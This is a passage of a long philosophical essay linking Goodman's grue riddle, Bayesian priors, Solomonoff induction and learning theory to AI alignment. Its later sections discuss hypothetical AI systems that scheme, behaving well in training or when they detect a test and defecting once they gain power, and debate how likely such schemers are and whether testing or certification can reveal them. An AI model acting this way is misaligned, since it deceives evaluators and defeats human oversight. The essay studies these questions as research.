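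The emeralds are still evidence for the grue hypothesis. Suppose the gemologist also considers a third hypothesis, that each emerald is green or blue at random with equal chances, and initially assigns a probability of 10% to green, 0.1% to grue and 89.9% to random. If the random hypothesis is true, the probability of ten green emeralds in a row is 1 in 1,024. After seeing them, she should assign about 98.2% to green, 0.98% to grue and 0.86% to random. Green and grue have each become almost ten times as probable, and the odds between them are still 100 to 1.

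Like the gemologist, someone who watches the robot with the gems during training ends with the same odds on the green goal versus the grue goal as she began with.

### Two emeralds and three priors

When the data don't change the odds between hypotheses, the prior determines the prediction. Neth (2026) gives a minimal example in *Gruesome predictions*. Someone will see two emeralds, each green (G) or blue (B), so the possible sequences are GG, GB, BG and BB. If the first emerald is green, only GG and GB remain, and the probability that the second is green is P(GG) / (P(GG) + P(GB)), where P is the prior probability.

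In this example an emerald is grue if it is green and comes first, or is blue and comes second. Both emeralds in GB are grue, neither in BG is, and GG and BB contain one grue emerald each. Each of the following priors spreads probability evenly over something:

| Spread evenly over | GG | GB | BG | BB | Chance of a second green after a first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the four sequences | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
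| the number of green emeralds (0, 1 or 2) | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| the number of grue emeralds (0, 1 or 2) | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The uniform prior over sequences makes learning impossible, even though it looks like the fairest choice for someone who knows nothing. It treats the colors of the emeralds as independent tosses of a fair coin, so even if the first 99 emeralds are all green, the chance that the hundredth is green is still 1/2. The mathematician George Boole noticed this in 1854.

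Spreading probability evenly over the number of green emeralds gives ordinary learning, in which a green emerald raises the chance of another from 1/2 to 2/3. Spreading it evenly over the number of grue emeralds lowers that chance to 1/3. This grue prior also initially favours neither colour, because the first emerald has an even chance of being green. It is symmetric between grue and bleen, just as the other prior is symmetric between green and blue, so the principle "treat the possibilities you can't tell apart equally" supports both priors.

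### Exchangeability

One way to exclude the grue prior is to require that order not matter. A prior is *exchangeable* if two sequences with the same number of green emeralds always have the same probability. The statistician Bruno de Finetti made this idea central to his account of induction in the 1930s.

With two emeralds, this rules out none of the three priors in the table, since each gives GB and BG the same probability. Someone could even have an ordinary reason to hold the grue prior. If she draws both stones from a bag that she is two-thirds sure holds one of each colour, a green first stone should make her expect a blue one next.

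Neth's example with three emeralds separates the priors. Now an emerald is grue if it is green and comes first, or is blue and comes second or third. The grue prior gives a probability of 1/4 to each possible number of grue emeralds, from none to three, and divides it among the sequences with that number:

- Three grue emeralds: GBB, with probability 1/4.
- Two grue emeralds: GBG, GGB and BBB, with 1/12 each.
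- One grue emerald: BGB, BBG and GGG, with 1/12 each.
- No grue emeralds: BGG, with 1/4.

GBB and BBG both contain one green emerald and two blue ones, but the grue prior assigns them probabilities of 1/4 and 1/12. The prior is therefore not exchangeable, and anyone who requires exchangeability can reject it.

A grue speaker can likewise require that two sequences with the same number of *grue* emeralds have the same probability. The prior that spreads probability evenly over the number of green emeralds fails this test, because it gives 1/4 to BBB and 1/12 to GBG, though each contains two grue emeralds. The uniform prior over sequences passes both tests, but under it, observing some emeralds doesn't change the probabilities for the others.

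Neth does offer a reason, independent of vocabulary, to prefer the green version. If someone draws emeralds at random, and their colours don't depend on when she looks at them, a bag with one green and one blue stone can yield either order. A prior that is certain of GB meets the grue speaker's requirement for two emeralds, but it describes this kind of drawing badly because it rules out BG. Like Thorn and Schurz's reason, this one rests on how the sample came about. Neth adds that someone who treats probabilities purely as personal degrees of belief may see no objective way to break the tie.

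For a trained system, exchangeability is the assumption that any training case could have changed places with any later one. Designers can arrange this for test cases set aside at random from the same pool but, as with random sampling, not for situations outside the training distribution.

Exchangeability also constrains predictions less than it seems to. A prior that is certain every emerald is green is exchangeable. Exchangeable priors also ignore order, so a learner who sees GBGBGBGB never expects the alternation to continue. With a uniform prior over the number of green emeralds, the probability that the next emerald is green stays at about 1/2, however long the pattern lasts.

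### The no-free-lunch theorem

Machine learning has a famous theorem built on the uniform prior. In its usual interpretation, all learning algorithms are equally good, which would make the whole field rather pointless. The original is due to Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. For a problem with two labels, it comes to this:

- There is a finite set of possible inputs, and every input has one of two labels.
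- A learning algorithm is any rule that takes a training set and returns a classifier, which labels every input. The training set must leave some inputs out.
- The error is the share of mistakes that the classifier makes on inputs outside the training set.
- If every possible labelling of the inputs is equally likely, then the expected error of every learning algorithm is exactly 1/2.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses the example of a bowl of oatmeal, which is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. That makes eight kinds of bowl, each either tasty or not. Suppose a learner has tried six kinds. There are four ways to label the two it has not tried. However the learner arrives at its guess about them, it is right about both in one of the four cases, wrong about one in two cases, and wrong about both in one, so its average error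 is 1/2.

The theorem therefore covers some perverse algorithms. Cross-validation, a standard way to choose among learning methods, holds back some of the data and picks the method that does best on it. "Anti-cross-validation" picks the method that does worst, and Wolpert showed that the two have the same average error.

The result depends on the assumption that all labellings are equally likely. Under this assumption, each untried bowl has an even chance of being tasty whatever the other bowls were like, just as each emerald was an independent coin toss under Neth's uniform prior. Sterkenburg and Grünwald endorse a 1995 criticism that this describes a universe in which nobody can learn anything. Unsurprisingly, all algorithms do equally well in such a universe.

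Wolpert (2020), *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that the uniform distribution is a tool for comparing algorithms, not a claim about the world. He argues that knowing real problems are not uniformly distributed doesn't tell us which algorithm suits them, and that algorithms again perform equally well when we average over all possible non-uniform distributions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this second average gives equal weight to every distribution, and that Wolpert needs to justify that choice.

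They seem right about this, so the theorem does not show that cross-validation and its opposite are equally sensible. But a weaker result holds without any assumption about how likely different labellings are. For every algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. For example, a learner that projects green will fail in a world where emeralds are grue, while one that projects grue will succeed. To prove the result, note that an algorithm's average error over all labellings is 1/2, so its error is at least 1/2 on some labelling. An algorithm that ignores the data and always outputs that labelling makes no errors on it. The average gives every labelling equal weight only as a way of counting, and does not assume that they are equally likely.

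#### What learning theory can guarantee

Other theorems do guarantee success, but they assume more than this result does. Aaronson (2011) presents a basic one in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. Suppose the true rule is on a list of H rules fixed in advance, and a learner finds a rule on the list that fits m randomly drawn cases. If m is at least (1/ε) × ln(H/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's rule will be wrong on no more than a fraction ε of further cases. With a million rules on the list, and ε and δ both set to 1%, 1,843 cases are enough.

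The list expresses an inductive bias, and the further cases must come from the same distribution as the training cases. Aaronson considers this second condition the theorem's most serious drawback. The green rule and the grue rule can both be on the list, and both will fit all 1,843 cases. The guarantee then holds for both, because it covers only cases like those in training, where the two rules agree.

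### Solomonoff's prior

Since data alone cannot choose a generalization, many people would add a preference for simple hypotheses. The most general version comes from Ray Solomonoff, who proposed in 1964 to measure simplicity by the length of computer programs. A universal machine U is a computer that can run any program, where each program is written as a string of 0s and 1s. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program that makes U output x.

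*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the prior weight of a string b as the sum of 2^(−ℓ) over all the minimal programs that make U print something starting with b, where ℓ is the program's length. Each extra bit of length therefore halves a program's contribution. The weight is roughly the chance that U would print b if its input were random coin tosses.

Emeralds can be coded as 0 for green and 1 for blue. In an ordinary programming language, a program that prints 0 forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then 1s forever, because the second has to count. The prior therefore favours green. But a language's basic operations are a matter of choice. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the switching program is shorter, so the same way of constructing a prior favours grue, just as grue is simpler than green for Goodman's speaker, whose basic words are "grue"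 and "bleen".

#### The invariance theorem

Solomonoff's defenders have a partial answer, the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines U and V there is a number c such that, for every x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

Let c be the length of a program that makes U imitate V. Putting this program in front of V's shortest program for x makes U output x, so the complexity of x on U is at most c more than its complexity on V. The number c depends on the two machines but not on x. The same argument works with the machines swapped, so the two measures of complexity never differ by more than a fixed amount.

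A fixed difference in program length can still decide which hypothesis the prior favours. Suppose the shortest program for the green hypothesis takes 100 bits on U and the shortest for the grue hypothesis takes 120. If we count only these programs, the prior odds in favour of green are 2²⁰ to 1, or about a million to 1. Suppose also that each machine can imitate the other with a 20-bit program. The theorem then allows the lengths on V to be 120 bits for green and 100 for grue, which makes the odds 2²⁰ to 1 in favour of grue. The odds on the two machines differ by a factor of about a trillion. An interpreter for an ordinary programming language is much longer than 20 bits, so the theorem allows even larger differences.

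Emeralds examined before t do not reduce this disagreement, since their likelihood ratio is 1. Observations for which the hypotheses predict different colours would reduce it quickly. If an instrument misreads one colour in a hundred, each green reading from a new emerald examined after t multiplies the odds in favour of green by 99. Four such readings multiply the odds by about 96 million, more than enough to reverse V's preference for grue.

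Although it is not very helpful here, the priors of different machines do converge as data accumulate. There is a separate grue hypothesis for every possible switching date, and the probabilities of these hypotheses cannot add up to more than 1. The total probability of the switches still to come must therefore shrink towards zero as the dates pass without a change. A learner in a green world will eventually be confident of green, whichever machine it started with.

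But "eventually" has no fixed length. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, proves that for any finite body of data, and any finite set of hypotheses that fit it, we can choose a language that puts those hypotheses in any order of simplicity. Any computable way of matching strings to hypotheses counts as a language, so we can give the shortest strings to whichever hypotheses we please. There is also no neutral language to start from. Whichever one we take as standard looks simplest, because all the others need an interpreter.

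Neth also points out that no computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly, so a real learner must use an approximation. Different computable approximations don't always converge. Someone who appeals to convergence to excuse the choice of machine therefore relies on a prior that nobody can use.

#### Is grue a small effect?

Aaronson is less worried about grue. He distinguishes how fast hypotheses lengthen as learning problems get larger from the fixed length added by a change of vocabulary. A language with "grue" and "bleen" but no "green" can define "green" once and reuse the definition, so hypotheses grow by only a constant amount. He concludes that our choice of colour words could matter when we predict emeralds, but that grue is a "small-n effect", which matters less as problems become more complicated. A larger gap appears only if one language can express things that the other cannot,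 such as deeper nesting of expressions.

Under a prior that halves with each added bit, the odds between two hypotheses that fit the same data depend on the difference in their lengths, because the length of the part they share cancels out. For example, a theory of the world might be a million bits long and have a rival that is identical except that emeralds are grue. If the rival is 20 bits longer, it is only 0.002% longer, but the prior odds against it are about a million to 1. In a language where it is 20 bits shorter, the odds favour it by the same amount.

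Aaronson also thinks Goodman's puzzle is more about the world than about our concepts. He writes that grue goes "against the grain of the world" and that no analysis of language will explain why. This suggests looking for that grain in the data.

### Ranking concepts by independence

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, has a method for inferring which features of a situation are basic and which are made out of others. It uses only facts about which features are statistically independent. Garrabrant (2021), *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, presents the method, and MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets*, the transcript of a talk, applies it to grue.

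Suppose every gem is green or blue and is first examined either early (before t) or late. There are then four kinds of gem, which we can sort by colour, by time, or by whether they are grue. Any two of these sortings determine the third, so nothing yet makes colour special.

Garrabrant models the four kinds as the results of underlying independent choices, called factors. The *history* of a feature is the smallest set of factors that determines it. One feature comes before another, and is more basic, if its history is a proper subset of the other's. The central theorem, in its unconditional form, is that the histories of two features share no factors exactly when the features are independent under every assignment of probabilities to the factors.

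Suppose that colour and time are independent in the data, and that we take this as a sign that their histories share no factor. A gem's time and whether it is grue together determine its colour, so every factor in the history of colour belongs to the history of time or of grueness. None belongs to the history of time, so they all belong to the history of grueness. If the histories of colour and grueness were the same, the history of colour would also determine time, which is possible only if time never varies. So the history of colour is a proper part of the history of grueness, and colour is the more basic feature.

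Numbers show when this works. Let 70% of gems be early, let colour be independent of time, and compare a world where 80% of gems are green with one where exactly 50% are:

| | 80% of gems are green | 50% of gems are green |
|---|---|---|
| Green among early gems | 80% | 50% |
| Green among late gems | 80% | 50% |
| Grue among early gems | 80% | 50% |
| Grue among late gems | 20% | 50% |

In the world with 80% green gems, colour and time are independent of each other, but grueness is independent of neither. 70% of green gems are grue, but only 30% of blue ones are. The method therefore ranks colour and time above grueness. Unlike description length, the test gives a grue speaker the same answer on the same gems, because it covers every way of sorting the four kinds of gem, whether or not that way has a short name.

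In the world where 50% of gems are green, grueness is as independent of time as colour is. The argument that puts colour before grueness then equally puts grueness before colour, so the method cannot rank them. A similar failure occurs when exactly half the gems are early, because grueness is then independent of colour. Exact halves are rare, but nearly even splits are also a problem. If 51% of gems are green, then 51% of early gems and 49% of late gems are grue, and it takes about 5,000 gems from each period for that gap to reach twice its standard error.

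A more common problem is that time may not vary. The proof requires that time can take both values, but every gem in the robot's training is early, so the test cannot be run.

Still, the method needs only gems from both periods, and nobody has to say which gem is the right one to fetch. A robot that had merely seen gems in varied circumstances, including some that resemble its later work, could have a non-arbitrary reason to treat colour as basic before it received any reward. This would not help with the left-wall goal, though, because neither colour nor position is defined in terms of the other.

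### Reading a goal off behaviour

In the results so far, the learner or observer sees only some of the cases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches a person act and tries to work out what the person wants. They find that the person's goal is not settled even if the machine is given the person's whole policy, meaning what he or she would do in every possible situation.

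A person's behaviour depends on what they want and how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore split a policy into a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if p applied to R gives the observed policy.

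Any reward function fits any policy, because it can be paired with a planner that produces that policy whatever the reward is. A person who always takes the green gem could love green gems, hate them but be very bad at avoiding them, or not care about gems at all.

The natural reply is that some of these stories are absurdly contrived, and that a preference for simple explanations will exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't. If π is the observed policy, three peculiar pairs all fit it:

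- The planner always produces π, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes whichever action has the *lowest* immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.

We can't learn what the person wants from any of these three pairs, but each is about as short as an explanation can be. Running the planner on the reward in any fitting pair produces π, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π itself. A few extra lines of code turn π into any of the three.

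The most natural explanation, a competent planner with reward R, fits the behaviour exactly as well as a planner that pursues the opposite of its reward, combined with −R. The second explanation adds only two minus signs to the program, so the two are almost equally complex, and choosing the simpler one does not establish whether the person's goal is R or −R.

Complexity depends on the language, as it did for Solomonoff, so a language could be designed in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. The theorems hold under the mild assumption that the language can express simple operations, such as negating a reward or picking the best of several actions, in short programs.

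Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture, without proof, that the explanation we would actually accept is much more complex than the peculiar ones. Their argument is plausible. A realistic account of a person must state how strong each of their biases is, for instance how far an irrelevant number can raise the price they will pay for chocolate, and why it raises the price of wine less. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and sometimes change their minds, so not all of these details are present in the behaviour.

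All the pairs imply the same policy, so the choice among them doesn't affect predictions of what somebody will do. It matters when a machine acts on the goal it has inferred. A helper that infers that its owner loves green gems will fetch more of them, and one that infers the opposite will take them away. People avoid such reversed conclusions about each other because they share assumptions about what a reasonable person wants and which mistakes are common. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and argue that a machine needs some of them from the start, because it cannot learn them from behaviour.

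## Whether finite testing can reveal an AI's goal

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows what a person would do in every possible situation. People who test an AI system see what it does in only a finite number of situations, though they sometimes also look at the activity inside it. The philosopher Marcus Arvan, of the University of Tampa, thinks such testing can never give them a reliable reason to believe that the system is *aligned*, meaning that it acts on human values. He argued this in the journal *AI & Society* and then for general readers in *Scientific American*.

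### Arvan's argument

Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, is concerned with large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The argument has three premises:

1. These models are too complex for anyone to read off which function they have learned. Arvan puts ChatGPT at about 1.75 trillion weights. Researchers must therefore infer the function from what a model does and from its internal activity.
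2. Such observations are finite and cover a tiny part of the situations a model could meet. No test has shown how a model behaves with real power over humanity, because no model has had it.
3. For every aligned function that fits the observations, infinitely many misaligned ones fit them too. A model might tell people the truth. Or it might tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lie.

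Arvan concludes that testing cannot reliably show a model to be aligned. In the journal paper he makes the stronger claim that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, however much good behaviour researchers have observed. That paper draws on Goodman's riddle and on Saul Kripke's related puzzle, in which a person's past sums do not settle which rule the person was following.

No model gained power over humanity on 1 January 2026, so Arvan's example is out of date, but the same function with a later date fits the record just as well.

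### From "not certain" to "probably misaligned"

Arvan's premises are nearly right, though calling the number of possible prompts uncountable is an exaggeration. The number is finite because a model reads a limited amount of text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 text units and room for 1,000 of them, there are about 10^4,699 full-length prompts. Nobody will ever test more than a tiny fraction of them, so testing alone can't rule out every misaligned function.

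In every science, infinitely many theories fit the available data. For example, infinitely many theories on which gravity stops at some future date fit every measurement anyone has made. Physicists do not conclude that gravity will probably stop, because infinitely many theories can have very little total probability.

Suppose a tester assigns 90% probability to a model always being honest, 5% to its starting to lie on day 1, 2.5% to day 2, and so on, halving each time, so that the infinitely many switching hypotheses total 10%. After ten honest days, the tester should be about 99.99% sure that the model is always honest. Another tester assigns 0.1% to permanent honesty and spreads the rest evenly over switches on each of the next 10,000 days. After the same ten days, this tester should still be 99.9% sure that the model will lie eventually. Arvan's premises don't determine which tester is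 right, because they include no way of weighting functions. Without one, he can't get from "many misaligned functions fit" to "misalignment is probable".

A defender might answer that simplicity is a fair guide to the laws of nature but a poor one to language models, because training can have complicated and unintended effects. This reply has some force, since a trained network contains many learned special cases and the law of gravity, as far as we know, contains none. But it is a claim about how networks learn. The three premises do not imply it, and researchers can investigate it.

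Arvan's example also includes the hypothesis that a model will be honest *until it has power*, which is more worrying than a switch on a particular date. Each passing day rules out one possible date, but a million honest answers from a powerless model don't change a tester's odds on this hypothesis, just as green emeralds observed before grue's switch date don't change the odds between green and grue. This switch also isn't arbitrary in the way grue's is, because a system with a goal that people would stop it from pursuing has a reason to wait until they can't. The rule "do whatever best serves this goal" contains no switch, yet it produces good behaviour before the system gains power and bad behaviour afterwards.

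His remedy is harder to defend. Arvan proposes to get AI to behave well the way societies get people to, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. Deterrence works only if we can predict how the system will respond to a threat. The goals "avoid punishment" and "avoid punishment until it has power" fit the same observations, so if the argument works against safety testing, it also works against deterrence.

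### Tests that the system recognises

Arvan also points out in Scientific American that language models can often detect when researchers are testing them and respond accordingly. This is his best point because it weakens the most promising answer to Goodman's riddle.

Thorn and Schurz justify projecting green by arguing that a stone would have the same colour whether or not anybody drew it for the sample. But a model that behaves well because it detects a test would have behaved differently if nobody had been testing it. Its good behaviour is like being grue, which depends on whether someone has examined the thing. Drawing more test cases at random from the tester's own collection will not help, because none of them is a case of real use.

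*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if a system can respond to signals that accompany evaluation, different hypotheses about its hidden aims can predict identical behaviour during evaluation. A finite record of that behaviour may therefore not be enough to identify the true hypothesis. The paper recommends gathering evidence beyond the system's outputs.

How much finite testing can reveal depends on how well the system recognises tests. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it takes a situation to be real and behaves well otherwise. If it mistakes one test in 100 for the real thing, its chance of passing 1,000 independent tests is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If it never makes that mistake, even a million tests will not catch it. Testers facing such a model should make their tests more realistic before they run more of them.

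### What a certificate could guarantee

A network's weights are fixed after training, and researchers can inspect them now, whereas gemologists cannot yet examine the emeralds of 2040. Together with the program that runs them, the weights determine everything the network will do, so one could try to prove that it is aligned.

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no procedure for doing this can have all three of the following properties:

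- *Soundness*: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- *Completeness*: it certifies every aligned system, for all possible inputs.
- *Tractability*: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

The argument combines two theorems, one of which is about computation. For a common kind of network, deciding whether a property holds on all inputs is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every network would also quickly solve a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. For systems that can run any program, Rice's theorem of 1953 rules out a general method even with unlimited time. Agarwal accepts that only the NP-hardness result applies to today's language models, because their memory and precision are limited.

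The other theorem is that a finite set of tests does not identify an aligned system. It assumes that for any such set there are two systems, one aligned and one not, that respond identically to every test. A procedure that uses only these responses must give both systems the same verdict, so it either certifies the misaligned one and is unsound, or rejects the aligned one and is incomplete. The argument is correct, but its assumption is essentially Arvan's third premise in mathematical form, so the theorem gives no independent support for that premise.

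Agarwal illustrates it with a system that has one adjustable number θ between 0 and 1. The system outputs 1 if its input x, also between 0 and 1, is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so tests that miss this interval cannot distinguish them. Suppose somebody chooses n test points and an opponent then moves the limit for alignment to the middle of the widest gap. A sound procedure must then reject aligned systems whose θ values span at least 1/(2(n + 1)) of the range, which is 5% for 9 tests and 0.05% for 999.

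This result depends heavily on the opponent's late move. If the tester knows beforehand that the limit is 0.05, one test at x = 0.05 is enough. An output of 1 means that θ is below 0.05, and the only aligned system that fails the test is the one with θ exactly 0.05. One test can cover the whole range because the tester knows that the system has a single threshold. If the system could switch back and forth at arbitrary points, the same test would give no information about any other input. The conclusions a tester can draw from a finite test therefore depend on which systems the tester has reason to consider.

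The proof also treats the procedure as seeing only inputs and outputs. It doesn't apply to a procedure that reads the weights, which in the example could look up θ. The NP-hardness result would still apply to such a procedure on large networks. Agarwal's experiment uses a weight-reading method that calculates a guaranteed lower bound on a network's output over a whole box of inputs, and so covers infinitely many inputs at once. The network had 32 hidden units and was trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. The method certified boxes covering up to 49% of the region but was inconclusive for boxes covering 64% or more. For the full square, its lower bound was 0.0002. But the network was right on only 95% of a grid of points, so the property may not have held everywhere in the square.

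Any two of the three properties are compatible, and Agarwal matches each pair to existing methods:

| Property given up | What remains | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Exact solvers that give a correct verdict on any network of a suitable kind | Time can grow exponentially, so they suit small or moderate networks |
| Completeness | Fast proofs that a system behaves well throughout a chosen range of inputs | No guarantee outside that range |
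| Soundness | Benchmarks and red teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour | A misaligned system can pass |

Current evaluations of language models all give up soundness. They can still estimate the risk if the tests resemble real use. When 3,000 randomly drawn conversations contain no failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, which could still mean up to about a million failures in a billion conversations. Agarwal adds that nobody has a true measure of alignment to check such estimates against, only substitutes such as the scores of human raters.

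*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that the trilemma survives even when the range of inputs is finite, using the chessboard as an example of a small world that is still intractable. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reads Agarwal more narrowly, as a limit on general procedures that leaves room for verifying restricted systems or particular properties. It also mentions monitoring systems while they are in use. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) describes a way around undecidability, which is to start from a finite set of models and operations that provably have the desired property and combine them into infinitely many larger systems that are guaranteed to have it. However, developers train language models whole rather than assembling them from proved parts.

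### Counting goals

A tester who wants a probability still has to decide how much weight to give a misaligned goal. One much-discussed approach is to count goals, which appears in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on *scheming*. A schemer is a system that behaves well in training to gain power later and use it for its own goal.

According to this argument, a system that is not scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, since it must want something close to what the training rewards. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because playing along now preserves its chance to pursue that goal later. So more of the possible systems that earn high reward are schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, which he admits is "not especially principled". It holds that there seem to be many ways to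 end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves serious weight unless there is some reason training would avoid them.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar point with a religious analogy. In his analogy, there is only one way to be Christ, who wants exactly what God wants. There are several ways to be Martin Luther, who follows the Bible, because he could identify it by different descriptions. There are far more ways to be Blaise Pascal, who behaves well because he expects to benefit.

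Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. It argues that training should produce networks that merely memorise their training data, because these can do anything on new data and so outnumber the networks that generalise, which must do something specific. In one experiment they cite, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible sums and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions from sums to answers get every training example right. The share of these that also get half the remaining sums right is too small for ordinary software to compute, yet networks trained on this task do learn to add new numbers.

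Networks can memorise their training data without learning to generalise. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data, and the resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training set but no better than chance on new cases. Their weights were close to those of an ordinary network that scored 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule of spreading probability evenly that gave three different predictions about Neth's second emerald. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the same point with Joseph Bertrand's chord puzzle. In the puzzle, someone draws an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and picks a random chord, meaning a straight line between two points on the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than the triangle's side is 1/3 if they pick the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if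 they pick a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if they pick a random midpoint inside the circle. "Random" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the choice is made.

The parody refutes arguments that count functions and treat them all as equally likely, but it doesn't show that schemers are improbable. Carlsmith answered with the example of Bob, whose town has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If all we know is that Bob ate out, Chinese is a reasonable bet. Learning that he went golfing the week before, although the town has far more cinemas than golf courses, should not change that bet much, but learning something about his taste in food would. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously in future systems at 0.1% or less. To support that estimate, they need evidence about what training favours,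 in addition to showing a fallacy in the opposing argument.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger's main reply is that the parody counts functions when it should count the networks that carry them out. In a simplified model, a network is a file of 1,000 bits, and training picks at random among all files that fit the training data. A program for a simple rule takes 100 bits and ignores the other 900, so 2^900 files carry out that rule. A memorising program uses 500 bits to store the training answers, and the other 500 determine what it does everywhere else. That makes 2^500 files, each with a different behaviour on new cases. The memorising functions vastly outnumber the simple one, but the simple rule has 2^400 times as many files as all of them put together.

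For real networks, the corresponding quantity is parameter volume, the share of possible weight settings that produce a given behaviour. When based on parameter volume, the argument correctly predicts that networks generalize. It also becomes an argument from simplicity, because shorter programs leave more bits free to vary.

But the same method can also support the argument for schemers. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, the researcher Steven Byrnes imagines a program that reads "The goal is", followed by whatever is in memory. Leaving the goal blank takes fewer bits than specifying it, which is another way of saying that a list of possible goals beginning with AARDVARK and ABACUS is much longer than a list containing only HELPFULNESS.

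We can add schemers to the example of the 1,000-bit file. Suppose an honest system needs g bits to specify the intended goal. A schemer's goal can be left to chance, but the schemer needs s bits of machinery for working out when to pretend. Schemers then outnumber honest systems by a factor of 2^(g − s). If g is 80 and s is 50, that factor is about a billion, and swapping the two values reverses the ratio. Byrnes argues that s is small for a powerful system, which needs the ability to plan and deceive anyway. He grants that scheming requires extra computation, since the system must keep track of both the truth and its story, and that this makes scheming less likely if training favours rules that run quickly. Carlsmith thinks this extra computation matters more than the bits saved on the goal.

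All of this assumes that a network has something like a slot for a goal, separate from the machinery that pursues it. Belrose and Pope doubt this, and treat a network's goals as our summary of its behaviour. They discuss Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. They think the puzzle need not have an exact answer, and care instead whether the frog, or the AI, does the right thing in situations it is likely to meet. But that is no longer enough when the situations change. One critic of their essay pointed out that humans evolved under pressure to leave descendants, yet South Korea's fertility rate has fallen to 0.78 children per woman.

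### Teal and black shapes

Zack Davis, a writer on the forum LessWrong, thinks the objection to counting is widely underrated, although he doesn't conclude that alignment is easy. He applied it to an analogy from an article about the dangers of advanced AI. In the analogy, the training data are a teal shape and the AI is a black shape that grows to fit it. A great many black shapes fit equally well, and most are nothing like what the makers intended.

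Davis objected that the analogy, taken literally, doesn't explain why today's AI works beyond its training data. Image classifiers mostly work on new images, and chatbots trained to follow instructions in English also follow them in other languages. Training must strongly favor some of the shapes that fit the data over others, and the analogy leaves this out.

His opponent replied that the preference doesn't solve the makers' problem. Several simple shapes may fit the data, and the one that training prefers may reflect regularities that people cannot see. Davis agreed that this happens. Image classifiers pick up patterns that predict the right label but that no human would notice, which is one reason tiny changes to an image can fool them. But he held that this is a different problem from the one in the picture.

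In that picture, the goal a network learns is close to random, whereas a hidden regularity, like the one behind the left-wall goal, could lead every run to the same wrong goal. The distinction is useful because developers can study a wrong goal that comes up every time, and perhaps remove it by changing the data. Davis's example is the agent that learned to go where the coin had always been. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to make the agent go for the coin, although astronomically many other rules also fitted the mixed episodes.

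The debate over *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* centered on much the same question. One reader argued that almost any reasonable way of spreading probability over minds makes friendly ones very rare, unless friendliness is built in. The post's author replied that almost no DNA sequence that yields an animal as clever as a mouse also gives it legs, yet evolution produces legs repeatedly. The author added that nobody knows how hard it would be to set up a training process that produces friendliness as reliably.

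The reader did not dispute that the details of training mostly determine which goal a network learns. Carlsmith accepts that good evidence about what training favours would quickly outweigh any count of possible goals. Belrose and Pope rest their low estimate of scheming partly on such evidence, including networks' tendency to learn smooth functions, whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. Both sides therefore treat the learner's inductive bias as decisive, and disagree about what it is. Even the reply on Arvan's behalf, that language models learn in complicated ways, is a claim about inductive bias. A scheming system must behave very differently when it sees its chance, and Belrose and Pope think a preference for smooth functions counts against that. But if the system represents "I could now get away with this" as a prominent feature, a large change in behaviour may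 need only a small change in the network's internal representation, and the same preference would do little to prevent it.

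## Proofs about what a network's architecture and training add

Carlsmith, Hubinger, Belrose and Pope all base their estimates on what training favours, which they have to guess for large networks. For small or simplified networks, mathematicians can calculate which functions a network is likely to learn and prove which changes of encoding would alter that result.

### Random weights produce simple functions

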